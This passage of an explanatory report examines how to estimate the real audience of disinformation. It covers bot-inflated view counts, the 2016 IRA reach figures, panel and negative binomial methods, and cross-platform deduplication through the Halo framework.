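Evidence on the real audience is thin. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written survey of 18 outlets' coverage, reports that Mother Jones put the post's likely reach at a few thousand X users. If each user saw it once, they would account for at most 1–2% of the 200,000 views counted. The reach estimate is second-hand, so it is only a rough order of magnitude.

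Even after good filtering, the view count for a post like this would still be far too high. Suppose that 5,000 of the 200,000 views are genuine, and that a filter removes 90 percent of the fake views and 2 percent of the genuine ones. It leaves 19,500 fake views and 4,900 genuine ones, for a total of 24,400, which is nearly five times the true figure. With the same error rates, the filter would give a nearly correct count for an ordinary post with 5 percent fake views.

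Bot inflation also makes it hard to compare campaigns over time. *Investigation* (2024), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined fake videos about US election fraud that used the same tactics as Operation Overload, another name for Matryoshka. None had yet passed 7,000 views, and even those views showed signs of inauthentic amplification. A rise from 7,000 to 200,000 views is nearly thirtyfold, but bots could account for all of it.

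The finding also doesn't apply to every Russian fake. On 20 October, videos appeared on X with baseless accusations of sexual assault against James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, and one post received more than 1.3 million views. Meduza reported that researchers attributed the videos to another operation, Storm-1516. Bloomberg's article was published four days before the videos appeared, so it can't be evidence about their views, which may be mostly genuine.

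### Signs of manufactured views, and how they mislead

Researchers without access to the platform's logs have to judge a view count by the evidence around it. Four signs of fake views are common, and each has innocent explanations.

**Few likes, replies or reposts for the number of views** can be a sign of bots that only load a post. Advertising can leave the same pattern, because X shows view counts on promoted posts and people seldom like advertisements. The comparison should use the post's impressions, not the video's view count, because X pools a video's views from every post that contains it. A small account that reposts a popular clip can therefore appear to have a million views and three likes. Fake views won't show this pattern if the operator also buys likes.

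**A high number of views relative to followers** is an unreliable sign of fake views. A post from an account with 40 followers can get 200,000 real views, because feeds now recommend many posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow. This sign would also flag AI-generated misleading posts too often, because in Drolsbach and colleagues' data these posts got more impressions than other misleading posts from accounts of similar size.

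If a post aimed at Texans gets most of its views at 4 a.m. Texas time, the viewers may be bots running on a schedule. They may also be real people in Europe or Asia, in which case the views are valid but shouldn't count toward the post's reach in Texas. Checking the timing requires repeated readings of the view counter, since a single total doesn't show when the views arrived.

**A sudden stop** in views can be a sign that they are fake, and the Matryoshka counts showed this pattern. But a YouTube count may also freeze while the company checks the playbacks, and the views may turn out to be genuine. A platform that removes a post from recommendations can also cut off a real audience within minutes. Operators can avoid a sudden stop by spreading the bot views over several days.

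A post with several of these signs is much more suspicious than a post with one. But the signs can only suggest that some views are fake, and don't show how many are genuine. They also don't identify the buyer, since anyone can send bots to someone else's post.

### What a fake count can still do

Bots are not people, and their views add nothing to reach. They can still help a post to reach people later.

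One route is the platform's recommendations, because bots can push the post into more feeds if the ranking system treats a burst of activity as a sign of interest. How well this works depends on which activity the system uses, and the platforms disclose little about that. YouTube says that its August 2026 change did not affect recommendations, so a bot that only triggers the first frame raises the public count and probably does little else. The Matryoshka posts had almost no likes or reposts, so a system that ranks by those reactions would have been unlikely to promote them.

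The other route is through people who see a post's view count, which is public on X. A count of 200,000 suggests that many others are interested, so a journalist may decide that a fake is worth covering and may repeat the number. The article then brings the claim to readers who would never have come across it on X, though most of them will see it debunked. The Insider did not link to the posts, to avoid helping them spread. The operators may also inflate the counts partly to impress whoever pays for the campaign, in which case a large count is better evidence of what they report to their client than of how many people they reached.

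Fake views also distort research. The second SIMODS study sampled posts in proportion to their views, so a post with 200,000 views, nearly all from bots, would be 40 times as likely to be sampled as a post with 5,000 genuine views, even if the same number of people saw both. If operators inflate the view counts of false posts more than news organisations inflate theirs, the estimated prevalence of disinformation rises, although no one has seen more of it.

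## Estimating how many people saw the content on one platform

Even with every fake view removed, a view count measures showings rather than people. There are four ways to estimate the number of people reached. The platform can calculate it from its own logs. Outsiders can use visible counts to set a lowest and a highest possible figure, record what appears in the feeds of a sample of users, or calculate reach from total views by assuming how unevenly those views are spread across people. The Russian campaign around the 2016 US election is a good test of these methods because two platforms and a team of academics all tried to measure its audience. Its posts predate generative AI, but the arithmetic is the same for any content.

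### 288 million views and 126 million people

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was an organisation in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media. When Congress asked in autumn 2017 how far Russian content had spread, Facebook gave a figure of 126 million people and Twitter (now X) gave a figure of 288 million views. These figures can't be used directly to compare the two audiences, because Facebook counted people and Twitter counted views.

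In *Testimony of Colin Stretch* (2017), Facebook's general counsel told the Senate Intelligence Committee that about 120 IRA Pages had published some 80,000 posts between January 2015 and August 2017. Facebook estimated that it might have served 126 million people at least one of them. Twitter's figure of 288 million covers 1 September to 15 November 2016. In a question reproduced in *Sean Edgett's Answers to Questions for the Record* (2018), Twitter's replies to the Senate Judiciary Committee, one senator describes that figure as views of election-related tweets from roughly 37,000 Russian bots.

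| | Twitter's 288 million | Facebook's 126 million |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Views | People (an estimate) |
| Source of the content | About 37,000 automated accounts linked to Russia | About 120 IRA Pages |
| Content | Election-related tweets | Everything the Pages posted, including shares |
| Period | 11 weeks | 2 years and 8 months |
| Location of viewers | Not specified | United States |

The second row matters because the IRA's Twitter accounts were mostly run by people, and there were far fewer of them than automated accounts. Twitter (2018) identified 3,841 IRA accounts with 175,993 tweets, of which 8.4 percent, or about 14,800, were about the election. The automated accounts produced 2.12 million election-related tweets. Even if that total included every IRA election tweet, they would make up less than 1 percent of it. So the 288 million comes mostly from other accounts and can't be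 used to estimate the IRA's audience.

The first total also went out of date within months, when Twitter found another 13,512 automated accounts and Edgett gave a new total of 454.7 million impressions, 58 percent more. The new total includes only the impressions each tweet received in its first seven days.

Facebook's testimony gives enough information to convert its figure of 126 million people into showings, a measure comparable to Twitter's views. Stretch said that Americans received more than 33 trillion stories in their News Feeds between 2015 and 2017, and that about 1 in 23,000 pieces of content came from the IRA. That implies about 1.4 billion showings, or about 11 for each of the 126 million people. If Facebook had published showings, as Twitter did, its headline number would have been about eleven times as large for the same campaign. An average American user received about 220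 stories a day, so at that rate they would have received one IRA item about every three and a half months.

### The platform's own figure

Facebook's reach figures for the IRA varied in quality, although a platform's figures should be the best available because only the platform has the logs. Stretch estimated that 11.4 million people in the US saw at least one of the advertisements. He worded the estimate of 126 million for the Pages' ordinary posts more cautiously. That estimate combines about 29 million people who received IRA posts directly, because they followed a Page or a friend had liked one of its posts, with roughly three times as many others reached through sharing.

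Most of the 126 million therefore comes from an estimate of how far the posts spread after people shared them. A senator asked Stretch whether Facebook could notify everyone who had received the posts. According to Fortune's *Facebook Pressured to Notify People Who Saw Russian Posts* (2017), he was not sure it could identify them, because the estimates relied on modelling instead of counts. Critics found this hard to believe of a company that tracks likes and clicks for advertisers. The testimony gives no margin of error for the 126 million.

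The figure also counts potential exposure, since a story that Facebook "served" may never have appeared on the person's screen. So 126 million is probably too high as a number of people who looked at something from the IRA, though nobody outside Facebook can tell by how much. (It also counts accounts, and some people have several.)

Privacy protection is another reason platforms and advertisers model reach. *Reach Measurement, Optimization and Frequency Capping In Targeted Online Advertising Under k-Anonymity* simulates a campaign aimed at 120 users whom the advertiser can identify only in groups of six, with a limit of three showings per person. If the log records six showings to one group, the ad could have reached all six people once each or only two people three times each. Reach is exact when the simulation tracks users individually, but the estimate is much less certain even when it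 groups them in pairs. The uncertainty is greatest at intermediate numbers of impressions, because when there are few, most go to someone new, and when there are many, nearly everyone has received one.

Researchers rarely get to work with platform logs, but González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) did so for *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, a joint project with Meta. They analysed about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021, and they had data on actual views, which earlier studies of online diffusion lacked. Most posts did not spread far, but the cumulative reach of the misinformation still came to millions. The paper describes reach as the individuals exposed to a reshared post, and in one of its research questions as the number of views. On either definition, adding up reach across posts counts someone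 ten times if they saw ten false posts.

### Limits from visible counts

Without the platform's help, an outsider can still set upper and lower limits on reach. It can't be higher than the number of people who use the platform or, apart from shared screens, the number of genuine views. It can't be lower than the number of distinct people who visibly interacted with the content, such as by following, liking or replying.

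For the IRA on Twitter, the upper limit is about 36 times the lower limit. The content's 288 million views exceed the number of Americans on Twitter, so the number of users sets the upper limit. That was about 51 million, based on a survey estimate that 21 percent of American adults used Twitter in 2016. For the lower limit, Twitter notified about 1.4 million Americans that they had followed IRA accounts or interacted with them. Twitter said that the notices would not go to everyone who had seen the content, and it could notify only people with an active email address. The true figure was therefore between 1.4 million and 51 million.

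Follower counts are also a poor guide to reach on Facebook. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Facebook said that about 1.8 million people followed at least one IRA Page, about a sixteenth of the 29 million who received the posts directly. Jonathan Albright, a researcher at Columbia University, had used Facebook's CrowdTangle tool to study the spread of the Russian material, but Facebook said in the same answers that CrowdTangle data could not show actual reach and that it had not used them for its own estimate.

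The range for a single post is usually wider still. An account can like a post on X only once, so 5,000 likes mean at least 5,000 accounts. At the rate in Drolsbach and colleagues' data, one like for every 200 impressions, that post would have about a million views, so its reach could be anywhere between 5,000 and a million. Purchased likes would make even the lower limit wrong. The same people may like several posts in a group, so the lower limit for the group is the largest number of likes on any one post, unless someone collects the account names and removes the repeats.

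The upper limit is useful when the view count is small. A video with 7,000 views on X did not reach a million people there, even if its makers or the press claim it did.

### Observing the feeds of a sample

Neither platform said how the showings were distributed among users. In 2023, a team whose lead authors were Greg Eady and Tom Paskhalis estimated that distribution for Twitter. Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*, interviewed another member, Joshua Tucker of New York University, about their method.

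The polling company YouGov had surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users who agreed to share their account names. The team listed every account each person followed, collected everything those accounts posted or retweeted in the eight months before the election, and searched that material for posts from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian. In 2016 a Twitter timeline consisted of posts and retweets from the accounts a person followed, so this collection came close to a full record of what each respondent could have seen.

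Russian posts appeared in the feeds of 63 percent of the respondents. That share of 51 million users is about 32 million Americans. If the sample can be treated as random, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 31 to 33 million people.

The feeds contained 786,634 posts from foreign influence campaigns (the study also covered China, Iran and Venezuela). Of these, 86 percent, or about 676,500, were Russian, an average of about 450 per respondent. Exposure was very uneven, with the most exposed 1 percent of users accounting for 70 percent of exposures and the most exposed 10 percent for 98 percent.

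| Respondents | Number of people | Share of Russian exposures | Average per person in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 1% | 15 | 70% | About 31,600 |
| Next 9% | 135 | 28% | About 1,400 |
| Least exposed 90% | 1,346 | 2% | About 10 |
| Everyone | 1,496 | 100% | About 450 |

The estimate of about 10 depends on a rounded percentage and could be anything from 8 to 13. About 550 of the 1,346 people in that group had no Russian posts, so the remaining roughly 800 averaged about 17 each, or two a month. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent had about four Russian posts a day, but the median for each week was zero. The 15 people with the most had about 130 a day.

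Almost nobody's exposure was close to the average of 450, and removing 15 people lowers that average to about 137. The share of respondents reached falls only slightly below 63 percent. A panel (a sample of people whose exposure researchers follow over time) therefore gives a good estimate of reach but a poor one of total impressions. A platform's public counter is better for total impressions, so there is good reason to use both.

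#### What the 32 million leaves out and includes

Tucker stressed in the interview that the 32 million is an estimate of potential exposure. Someone who follows ten accounts and checks Twitter every day will see everything those accounts post, while someone who follows 10,000 and looks once a month will see very little. The team collected 1.2 billion posts, or about 800,000 per respondent, which is some 3,300 a day, and few people read that many.

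A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. If everyone looked at 220 of the 3,300 posts available each day, they would see one in fifteen. The 220 is the number of stories that Facebook served to an average American. A person with 17 Russian posts in the feed would have a chance of (14/15)^17, or about 31 percent, of missing them all. If the lightly exposed respondents all had exactly 17, the estimate would fall from 32 million to about 24 million, and it would fall further if some had only two or three. The heavily exposed respondents would have seen many of the posts on any reasonable assumption. The 24 million is only an illustration, because the one-in-fifteen figure uses a number from another platform and treats all users alike.

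Tucker calls the estimate a ceiling, which is accurate for posts that came through followed accounts. It excludes posts that people found through search and posts from Russian accounts that Twitter never identified. Twitter also wrongly included some accounts on its list, at first attributing 228 accounts to Russia that it later connected to Venezuela. People who let researchers look up their accounts may also differ from those who refuse, though the team found that its sample resembled American voters and Twitter users on basic demographics.

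Sample size is a more serious problem when researchers apply the method to a single fake. The IRA's campaign ran for years and reached a majority of the panel. Suppose one video reaches 20,000 of 51 million users. The expected number of viewers in a panel of 1,496 is 0.6, and more often than not the panel will contain none. When a panel contains no viewers, a standard rule puts the upper limit of the 95 percent interval at three divided by the sample size, which is 0.2 percent here, or about 100,000 people. So this panel could not distinguish a video that nobody saw from one with 100,000 viewers. It would do better with a video that reached a million people. About 29 of them would be in the panel, and the 95 percent interval would run from roughly 650,000 to 1.35 million.

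### Modelling the frequency distribution

Media planners have a method for when they know total views but not who saw them. They assume that each person has their own rate of coming across the content, that views arrive at random at that rate, and that the rates vary between people according to a gamma distribution, a family of curves that runs from nearly equal to extremely lopsided. Together these assumptions give a *negative binomial* distribution of views per person, and the share of people with no views has a simple formula. Everyone else counts as reached:

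reach = *N* × (1 − (1 + *m*/*k*)^(−*k*))

*N* is the number of people who could have seen the content. *m* is the average number of views across all of those people, or total views divided by *N*. *k* describes how evenly the views are spread. When *k* is large, everyone has much the same chance of a view, and the formula approaches *N* × (1 − e^(−*m*)), the result if views fall on people at random. As *k* gets closer to zero, a few people account for nearly all the views.

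With *N* = 51 million users and 288 million views, *m* is 5.65. The last column repeats the calculation with Twitter's revised total.

| Spread of views | Reach with 288 million views | Average frequency | Reach with 454.7 million views |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 51 million | 5.7 | 51 million |
| *k* = 1 | 43 million | 6.6 | 46 million |
| *k* = 0.3 | 30 million | 9.5 | 33 million |
| *k* = 0.1 | 17 million | 17 | 18 million |

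These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of how many Americans saw Russian tweets. The views may have come from anywhere in the world, while the 51 million are American adults. The row for *k* = 0.3 is close to the panel's 32 million only by coincidence, because the panel covered eight months and IRA accounts instead of automated ones, and it included posts that people may not have looked at.

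The table shows that *k* affects reach the most. Correcting the view total by 58 percent changes reach by less than 10 percent in every row, while changing *k* from 1 to 0.1 cuts it by more than half. Public data include views but not *k*, so the formula replaces one unknown (average frequency) with another.

#### Where to get *k*

Analysts usually measure *k* on a sample and reuse that value. *Modeling Page Views Across Multiple Websites* tested models of this family on nearly 3,000 internet advertising schedules and found them significantly more accurate than earlier ones. *Online Appendix for “Optimal Internet Media Selection”* (2009) reports that, for a single website, the negative binomial model predicted reach in a later period with an error of about 10 percent, against 13 to 14 percent for competing models. A planner who has fitted the model to one week of data can also predict reach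 over four weeks by multiplying *m* by four and keeping *k* the same. With *k* = 0.3 and an average of one view per person per week, reach is 36 percent after one week and 55 percent after four, although the number of views has quadrupled.

That record is for advertising on websites with large and regular audiences, and a value of *k* from one kind of content does not suit another. In the appendix's example of three popular Korean sites, 74 percent of people had at least one exposure and average frequency was 5.19. The formula matches these figures when *k* is about 0.7. To match the panel's result for the IRA, 63 percent reached with an average of 450 exposures, *k* has to be about 0.12. For 288 million views of Russian tweets, the formula would give about 40 million people with the Korean value and about 19 million with the panel's value.

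The model also underestimates how concentrated exposure was in the panel. With *k* at 0.12, it gives the most exposed 1 percent of users about 21 percent of all exposures, but they actually had 70 percent. Matching the 70 percent would require a *k* of about 0.013, which would put reach at around 13 percent of users instead of 63 percent. No single value of *k* can reproduce both the small group with enormous exposure and the large group with a little. For estimating reach, it is better to choose *k* to match the share of people with no exposure and accept that the model will be wrong about the heaviest users.

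### Concentration across users and across posts

Views can be concentrated in a few posts or among a few users, and these have opposite effects on reach. If 100 people each see the same post once, the views are concentrated in one post but spread evenly across users, and reach is 100. If one person sees 100 different posts once each, the views are spread evenly across posts but concentrated in one user, and reach is one.

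Public data show only how views are spread across posts. A few posts get most of the views, as González-Bailón and colleagues found on Facebook and as was also the case in the SIMODS sample on TikTok, but those posts may still have reached many people. One post with 10 million views has probably reached more people than a thousand posts with 10,000 views each from an account with a fixed set of followers, because a feed is less likely to show someone the same post repeatedly than to show them many posts from an account they follow.

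On Twitter in 2016, 1 percent of the Russian accounts produced 89 percent of the Russian material in respondents' feeds, and 1 percent of the respondents had 70 percent of the exposures to it. Some concentration across users is normal, but the 70 percent figure is unusually high. The most exposed 1 percent had 24 percent of the exposures to posts from American news media and 37 percent of those to posts from politicians.

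Strong Republicans also had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. For almost everyone, other political content was far more common. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed had 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians, compared with four Russian posts. The study found no measurable effect of the Russian posts on how people voted.

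Most of the exposure came from ordinary accounts retweeting Russian accounts, rather than from users following the Russian accounts directly. By election day, retweets made up 75 to 80 percent of exposure, which is why follower counts are a poor substitute for reach. Similarly, González-Bailón and colleagues report that on Facebook in 2020, a small number of active users spread misinformation to millions through long chains of resharing. A study that counted only the people who shared false content would therefore miss most of its audience.

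### Person-level evidence on AI-generated content

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured exposure to AI-generated disinformation as Eady's team did for the IRA, by following identified people, recording what their feeds contained and counting how many had encountered it. The published work on AI-generated content samples posts, so it estimates how common the content is, not how many people saw it.

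Surveys come closest to measuring how many people saw the content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how labels that credit AI affect trust, asks participants whether they have come across a social media post that they knew or suspected involved AI-generated content, how AI was used and what gave it away, and invites them to submit a screenshot. The answers depend on what participants recognize, so they leave out convincing fakes taken for real photographs and include real photographs mistaken for fakes. The definition given to participants covers any post that AI created or modified in whole or in part, so a yes may refer to a retouched holiday picture. Researchers can use a screenshot to check a yes, but they have no equivalent check on a no.

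Repeating the 2016 method would be harder now. Eady's team could rebuild a feed from a list of followed accounts, and the same was largely true of Facebook in 2020, where only advertisements came from outside a user's network of friends, Pages and Groups. Such a list is not enough to rebuild a feed that recommends posts from strangers. Researchers would have to record what appears on each participant's screen, with the participant's consent, on phones as well as computers. That would be more intrusive and expensive, and would probably put more people off taking part. Unlike the 2016 method, though, it would show which posts actually appeared.

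Researchers would also have to decide which of the recorded items were AI-generated. Eady's team could match account names against Twitter's list, but a detector makes mistakes. These mistakes distort estimates of reach much more than estimates of prevalence, because a single false alarm is enough to count a person as reached. The system that caught the most AI-generated images in Chrysidis and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 31 percent of genuine ones. At that rate, a participant who saw only ten images, all genuine, would have a 98 percent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.69^10). Even a detector that was wrong about only 1 percent of genuine images would flag at least one for 87 percent of people who had seen 200 of them, so most people would appear to have seen AI-generated content whether or not they had.

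Human reviewers would therefore have to check each participant's flagged items until they confirmed a genuine case or had checked them all. This is practical for a panel of 1,500, because one confirmed item is enough to count a participant as reached. The result would still be a lower limit on potential reach among the participants, because it would leave out fakes that both the detector and the reviewers miss.

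## Counting each person once across accounts and platforms

Most of the methods so far estimate the audience on one platform, and they often count accounts rather than people. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining reach and frequency*, notes that no advertising system observes people directly. When a fake circulates on several platforms, counting the people who saw it requires converting accounts to people on each platform and then correcting for those who saw it on more than one.

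### Accounts and people on one platform

An account count can err in either direction.

| Situation | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| One person has two accounts, and both receive the fake | Too high |
| Several people share an account, or a device that stays logged in | Too low |
| Someone watches without logging in | Too low if the platform counts only accounts; too high if it counts the browser as a new viewer and the person also watches while logged in |
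| A fake account loads the post | Too high |
| Someone replaces a lost or banned account during the period | Too high, if both accounts received the fake |

Social media companies have published estimates for some of these. In its 2021 annual report, Meta estimated that duplicate accounts, which people keep in addition to a main one, made up about 11 percent of Facebook's monthly active users worldwide. It put false accounts, which include profiles for pets and businesses as well as spam accounts, at about 5 percent. Meta's staff reviewed a limited sample of accounts, and the company warned that the true numbers could differ. Twitter estimated in its report for the same year that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5 percent of the daily users who could be shown ads. These estimates are now five years old, and neither report included an estimate of how many people share an account.

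Subtracting 16 percent from a count of 10 million Facebook accounts, to get 8.4 million people, probably removes too many duplicates, because a second account inflates reach only if *both* accounts received the content. Suppose that a platform has 100 accounts, 11 of them duplicates, and that a video reaches 20 of the 100. If a person's two accounts receive posts independently, the chance that both get the video is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. On average, 11 × 0.04 = 0.44 people are then counted twice, and the count of 20 is about 2 percent too high. If the two accounts always receive the same posts, 11 × 0.2 = 2.2 people are counted twice, and the count is about 12 percent too high. Most pairs of accounts probably fall between these two cases, since a person's work and private accounts follow different people but reflect the same interests.

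The same subtraction may remove far too few false accounts, because the 5 percent is an average over all of Facebook and bots aren't spread evenly across audiences. The audience for the celebrity fakes on X in autumn 2026 was probably almost entirely bots, whatever the share of bots on X as a whole.

When an advertiser sets up a campaign, Meta displays its "Potential Reach", an estimate of how many people the advertisement could reach. A group of American advertisers sued in 2018, arguing that the figure actually estimated accounts. In *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the advertisers sue for damages as a class and stated that accounts outnumbered people throughout the period in question. Businesses and clubs have accounts, some people have several, and both people and bots create fake ones. Meta had tried to improve the estimate by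 removing fake and duplicate accounts and by counting only accounts that had been shown an advertisement in the previous thirty days.

The opinion doesn't give the size of the gap. The parties dispute it, and it varies with each campaign's targeting, so no single correction factor would suit every audience. MediaPost's *Meta Can't Force Advertisers To Arbitrate Claims Over Inflated Metrics* reports that the suit drew on a study by the Video Advertising Bureau, a trade body, which found that in every US state, Facebook's audience estimate exceeded the population. Travel within the country could explain an excess in some states but not in all of them, because Americans visiting one state are absent from another. The Bureau's members compete with Facebook for advertising money, but the comparison is simple enough for anyone to repeat.

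Cohen Milstein, which represented the advertisers, wrote its *Plaintiffs' Trial Brief* (2025) for a trial on 14 October 2025. Less than two weeks before that date, according to Courthouse News, Meta returned to the appeals court to argue that the advertisers had agreed to arbitration. The trial judge later denied Meta's motion. Potential Reach is a forecast for advertisers, not a measurement of who saw something, so the disputed gap should not be applied to the audience of a fake. Only the direction of the error carries over on Facebook, where the causes the court lists are still present.

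### From several platforms to one audience

Suppose that a fake video has reached 10 million people on one platform, 6 million on a second and 4 million on a third, in a country of 50 million, and that these figures already count people and not accounts. If everyone on the two smaller platforms also saw the video on the largest, it reached 10 million people. If nobody saw it twice, it reached 20 million, which is the *summed reach*. Without more information, the combined audience can be anything between the largest single figure and the sum. (If the sum exceeds the population, the population is the upper limit.)

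Analysts often start from the assumption that audiences overlap only by chance. The first platform reached 20 percent of the country, so a randomly chosen person has an 80 percent chance of having missed the video there. The chances of missing it on the others are 88 and 92 percent. If the three are independent, the chance of missing it everywhere is 0.80 × 0.88 × 0.92, or about 64.8 percent, and everyone else has seen it at least once:

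combined reach = *N* × (1 − (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × (1 − *r*₃))

*N* is the population and each *r* is the share of it that one platform reached. Here the result is 50 million × 0.352, or 17.6 million. Adding the platforms' reach together gives 20 million, which is about 14 percent too high.

Assuming that audiences overlap only by chance usually gives too high a total, because people who spend hours on one platform tend to use others heavily too, and people whose interests bring a political fake into one feed are more likely to see it in another. If heavy users make up a fifth of the country and half of each platform's audience, applying the formula separately to them and to everyone else gives 7.2 million and 9.2 million people, a total of 16.4 million. The total falls further as the three audiences draw more on the same people.

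| How the audiences overlap | People reached |
|---|---|
| Everyone on the smaller platforms also saw it on the largest | 10 million |
| Heavy users (a fifth of the country) supply 80% of each audience | 13.2 million |
| Heavy users supply half of each audience | 16.4 million |
| By chance | 17.6 million |
| The largest platform reaches only the older half of the country, and the other two only the younger half | 19.0 million |
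| Not at all | 20 million |

Overlap can also be smaller than chance would produce, as with the older and younger halves in the table. Platforms that divide the public by age or language share few viewers, so adding their audiences gives a nearly correct total.

For one political video on three general-interest platforms, the total is probably below 17.6 million, and data on who uses which platform can narrow the estimate further. If a survey shows that only 30 million of the 50 million people use any of the three, the other 20 million could not have seen the video there. If the audiences overlap by chance among the 30 million, the total is 16.1 million people. The first estimate was higher only because it assumed chance overlap among all 50 million.

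Advertisers use the term *incremental reach* for a channel's audience minus anyone another part of the campaign had already reached (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining incremental reach*). If the audiences overlap by chance, the first two platforms together reach 14.8 million people, and the third adds 2.8 million, not its full 4 million. A news report that a fake "has now reached another 4 million people on TikTok" would usually overstate how much its audience had grown.

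Chance overlap hardly matters for small audiences. If the three platforms had reached 100,000, 60,000 and 40,000 people in the same country, the formula would subtract only about 250 from the total of 200,000. But the overlap between small audiences is the least likely to be random. If a fake circulates among the followers of one conspiracy theory, the two smaller audiences may be mostly people who are also in the largest, and the formula would then give nearly double the true figure of about 100,000.

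The direct remedy is to follow the same people across accounts and platforms. A single-source panel measures the same people's use of several media, so one dataset links that use without modelling (Rijo, 2026). Suppose that in a random panel of 2,500 people, 500 saw the video on the first platform, 300 on the second and 200 on the third, and that these were 800 different people. Chance overlap would have produced about 880 different people. Combined reach would then be 32 percent of the country, or 16 million people, with a margin of error of about 0.9 million either way. For the fake with 100,000 viewers, the same panel would contain about five of them, too few to estimate overlap.

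### How Halo removes duplicates

Large advertisers want to know how many people a campaign reached across television, YouTube, Facebook and other media, but no platform will share its logs with a competitor. The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) organised a project with platforms and measurement companies to solve this problem. *The Halo Cross-Media Measurement Framework* (WFA, 2023) describes the method and the open-source software. The national services Origin, in Britain, and Aquila, in the United States, use the framework.

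1. A survey establishes the size and make-up of the population. The software then creates one *virtual ID* for every person in it, with an age, a sex, a location and so on, so that the virtual population matches the real one in its proportions. No virtual ID corresponds to a particular real person.
2. The operator recruits a panel, preferably one that covers all the media for the same people. Panellists agree that the platforms may share the logs of what they saw. The panel company sends encrypted identifiers, the platform uses them to search its logs, and the matching records come back encrypted, so the platform doesn't learn who is on the panel.
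3. A modelling company uses the panel to work out how logins and devices relate to people and how audiences overlap. It builds a separate model for each platform.
4. Each platform runs its own logs through its model, which attaches one or more virtual IDs to every recorded showing. It can attach several where people watch together or share an account, and it can give the same ID to different logins. The logs stay on the platform's systems.
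5. For a given campaign, each platform compresses its list of virtual IDs into a summary called a sketch, encrypts it and sends it off. A group of independently operated servers combines the sketches without decrypting them. It adds a little random noise, so that nobody can tell whether a particular user was in the data, and returns one reach figure and one frequency distribution.

Suppose a video is shown four times on one platform, and these showings get the IDs 3, 3, 8 and 15. It is also shown twice on another platform, and these showings get 8 and 21. The combined list contains four different IDs, so reach is four, with six impressions and an average frequency of 1.5. Adding the platforms' separate reach figures, three and two, would have given five.

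The two showings with the ID 8 may well have gone to different real people. The model only has to estimate the total overlap accurately across a large audience, which is why the WFA warns that single IDs are of little use for targeting. Television needs an extra step because broadcasters have no server log of every viewer. *Cross-media measurement with Virtual People* (Koehler, 2021) explains that the method extrapolates television audiences from panels and from set-top boxes or smart TVs.

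The WFA reports that a British trial closely reproduced the panel's results, but the project's sponsors ran that trial, and Green (2025) wrote in *Next steps for Halo and cross-media measurement in 2026* that the first full audit of the technology was still ahead. The design also suits big campaigns better than small ones, partly because the noise that protects users is negligible for an audience of 5 million but can matter a good deal for one of 5,000. The overlap is also based on what panellists watch in general, so the model could underestimate how many viewers platforms share for content with an unusual audience, such as the conspiracy theory's followers.

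### Origin and Aquila in late 2026

Origin opened to all British advertisers in July 2025. It first covered conventional television, online video and online display advertising, then added TikTok and Amazon later that year, according to The Media Leader's *Fifty5Blue to take minority stake in Origin, enters talks with Isba*. Origin claims to cover about 60 percent of the British advertising market. Its panel was planned to have 10,000 adults but launched with 2,500 people, or 2,500 homes according to *Has Origin failed?*, a critical article by the media consultant Lebbon.

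The Media Leader counts just under 70 brands participating in Origin, but that may be too high, because ISBA, the advertisers' association that owns Origin, describes its almost 70 supporters as including agencies and media companies. Users have given Origin mixed reviews, partly because it doesn't yet cover all media. Lebbon accepts that the method is widely regarded as sound, but considers more than £60 million of investment poorly spent. He objects mainly to the cost of building new panels and to relying on platforms that have little reason to be transparent.

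Origin and Barb, which measures British television audiences, also disagree about what to count. Barb moved from minute-by-minute to second-by-second reporting to meet the Media Rating Council's standard, while Origin wanted to report every measurable impression, including those below the standard's threshold. Even if two services deduplicated viewers with the same virtual IDs, they would get different reach figures if they defined a view differently.

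Origin's chief executive left in May 2026 and its chief research officer in July. ISBA then entered exclusive talks with Fifty5Blue, the company that runs the panel, about an investment. They planned to complete the deal in late November, with ISBA keeping majority ownership.

Aquila belongs to the Association of National Advertisers (ANA). In March 2025 Marketing Dive reported that its panel had 2,000 homes, with a target of 5,000 homes and about 8,000 people. Trials with advertisers began late that year. MediaPost's *ANA Rolling Out Aquila In 30 Days*, from March 2026, describes a commercial launch with data from Meta, YouTube and conventional television, with TikTok, Amazon and iHeartRadio to follow in the second half of the year. Aquila had 27 clients at the time. Uber, which tested the service, found that its advertisements were reaching a wider audience than planned, at less than half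 the planned frequency. By the end of September, the service was planning to add more kinds of media, according to MediaPost's *Aquila Poised To Cross Even More Media* (2026).

These reports do not list X as a partner of either service, although much of the research on AI-generated fakes is done on X.

### Political advertisements made with AI

Halo's method could work for paid political advertisements made with AI. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an advertisement in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke words that the real Schumer had given to a reporter. If a campaign buys time for such a video on YouTube, Facebook and television, it holds the account that placed every copy. Generative AI makes it cheap to produce 500 versions for different groups of voters, but the buyer can still group them as one campaign,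 and Halo would count a voter who saw nine of them as one person.

Only the buyer would learn the result, because each advertiser has to opt in with each platform and Halo releases its figures only to authorised users who request them. A journalist or election regulator trying to find out how many people saw the fake Schumer advertisement would need the committee's cooperation, or a law requiring it. The figure would also leave out people who saw the advertisement only in a supporter's repost or on a news programme.

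Public advertising archives are more open but less complete. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish an archive of the advertisements they carry, with the total number of users each one reached on that platform. If ten versions of a video each reached 100,000 users, researchers can't tell from these totals whether the campaign reached 100,000 people, a million, or some number in between. There is also less political advertising to study in the EU, because Meta and Google stopped accepting it there in October 2025, ahead of new transparency rules. TikTok doesn't accept paid political advertisements at all.

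### Unpaid disinformation

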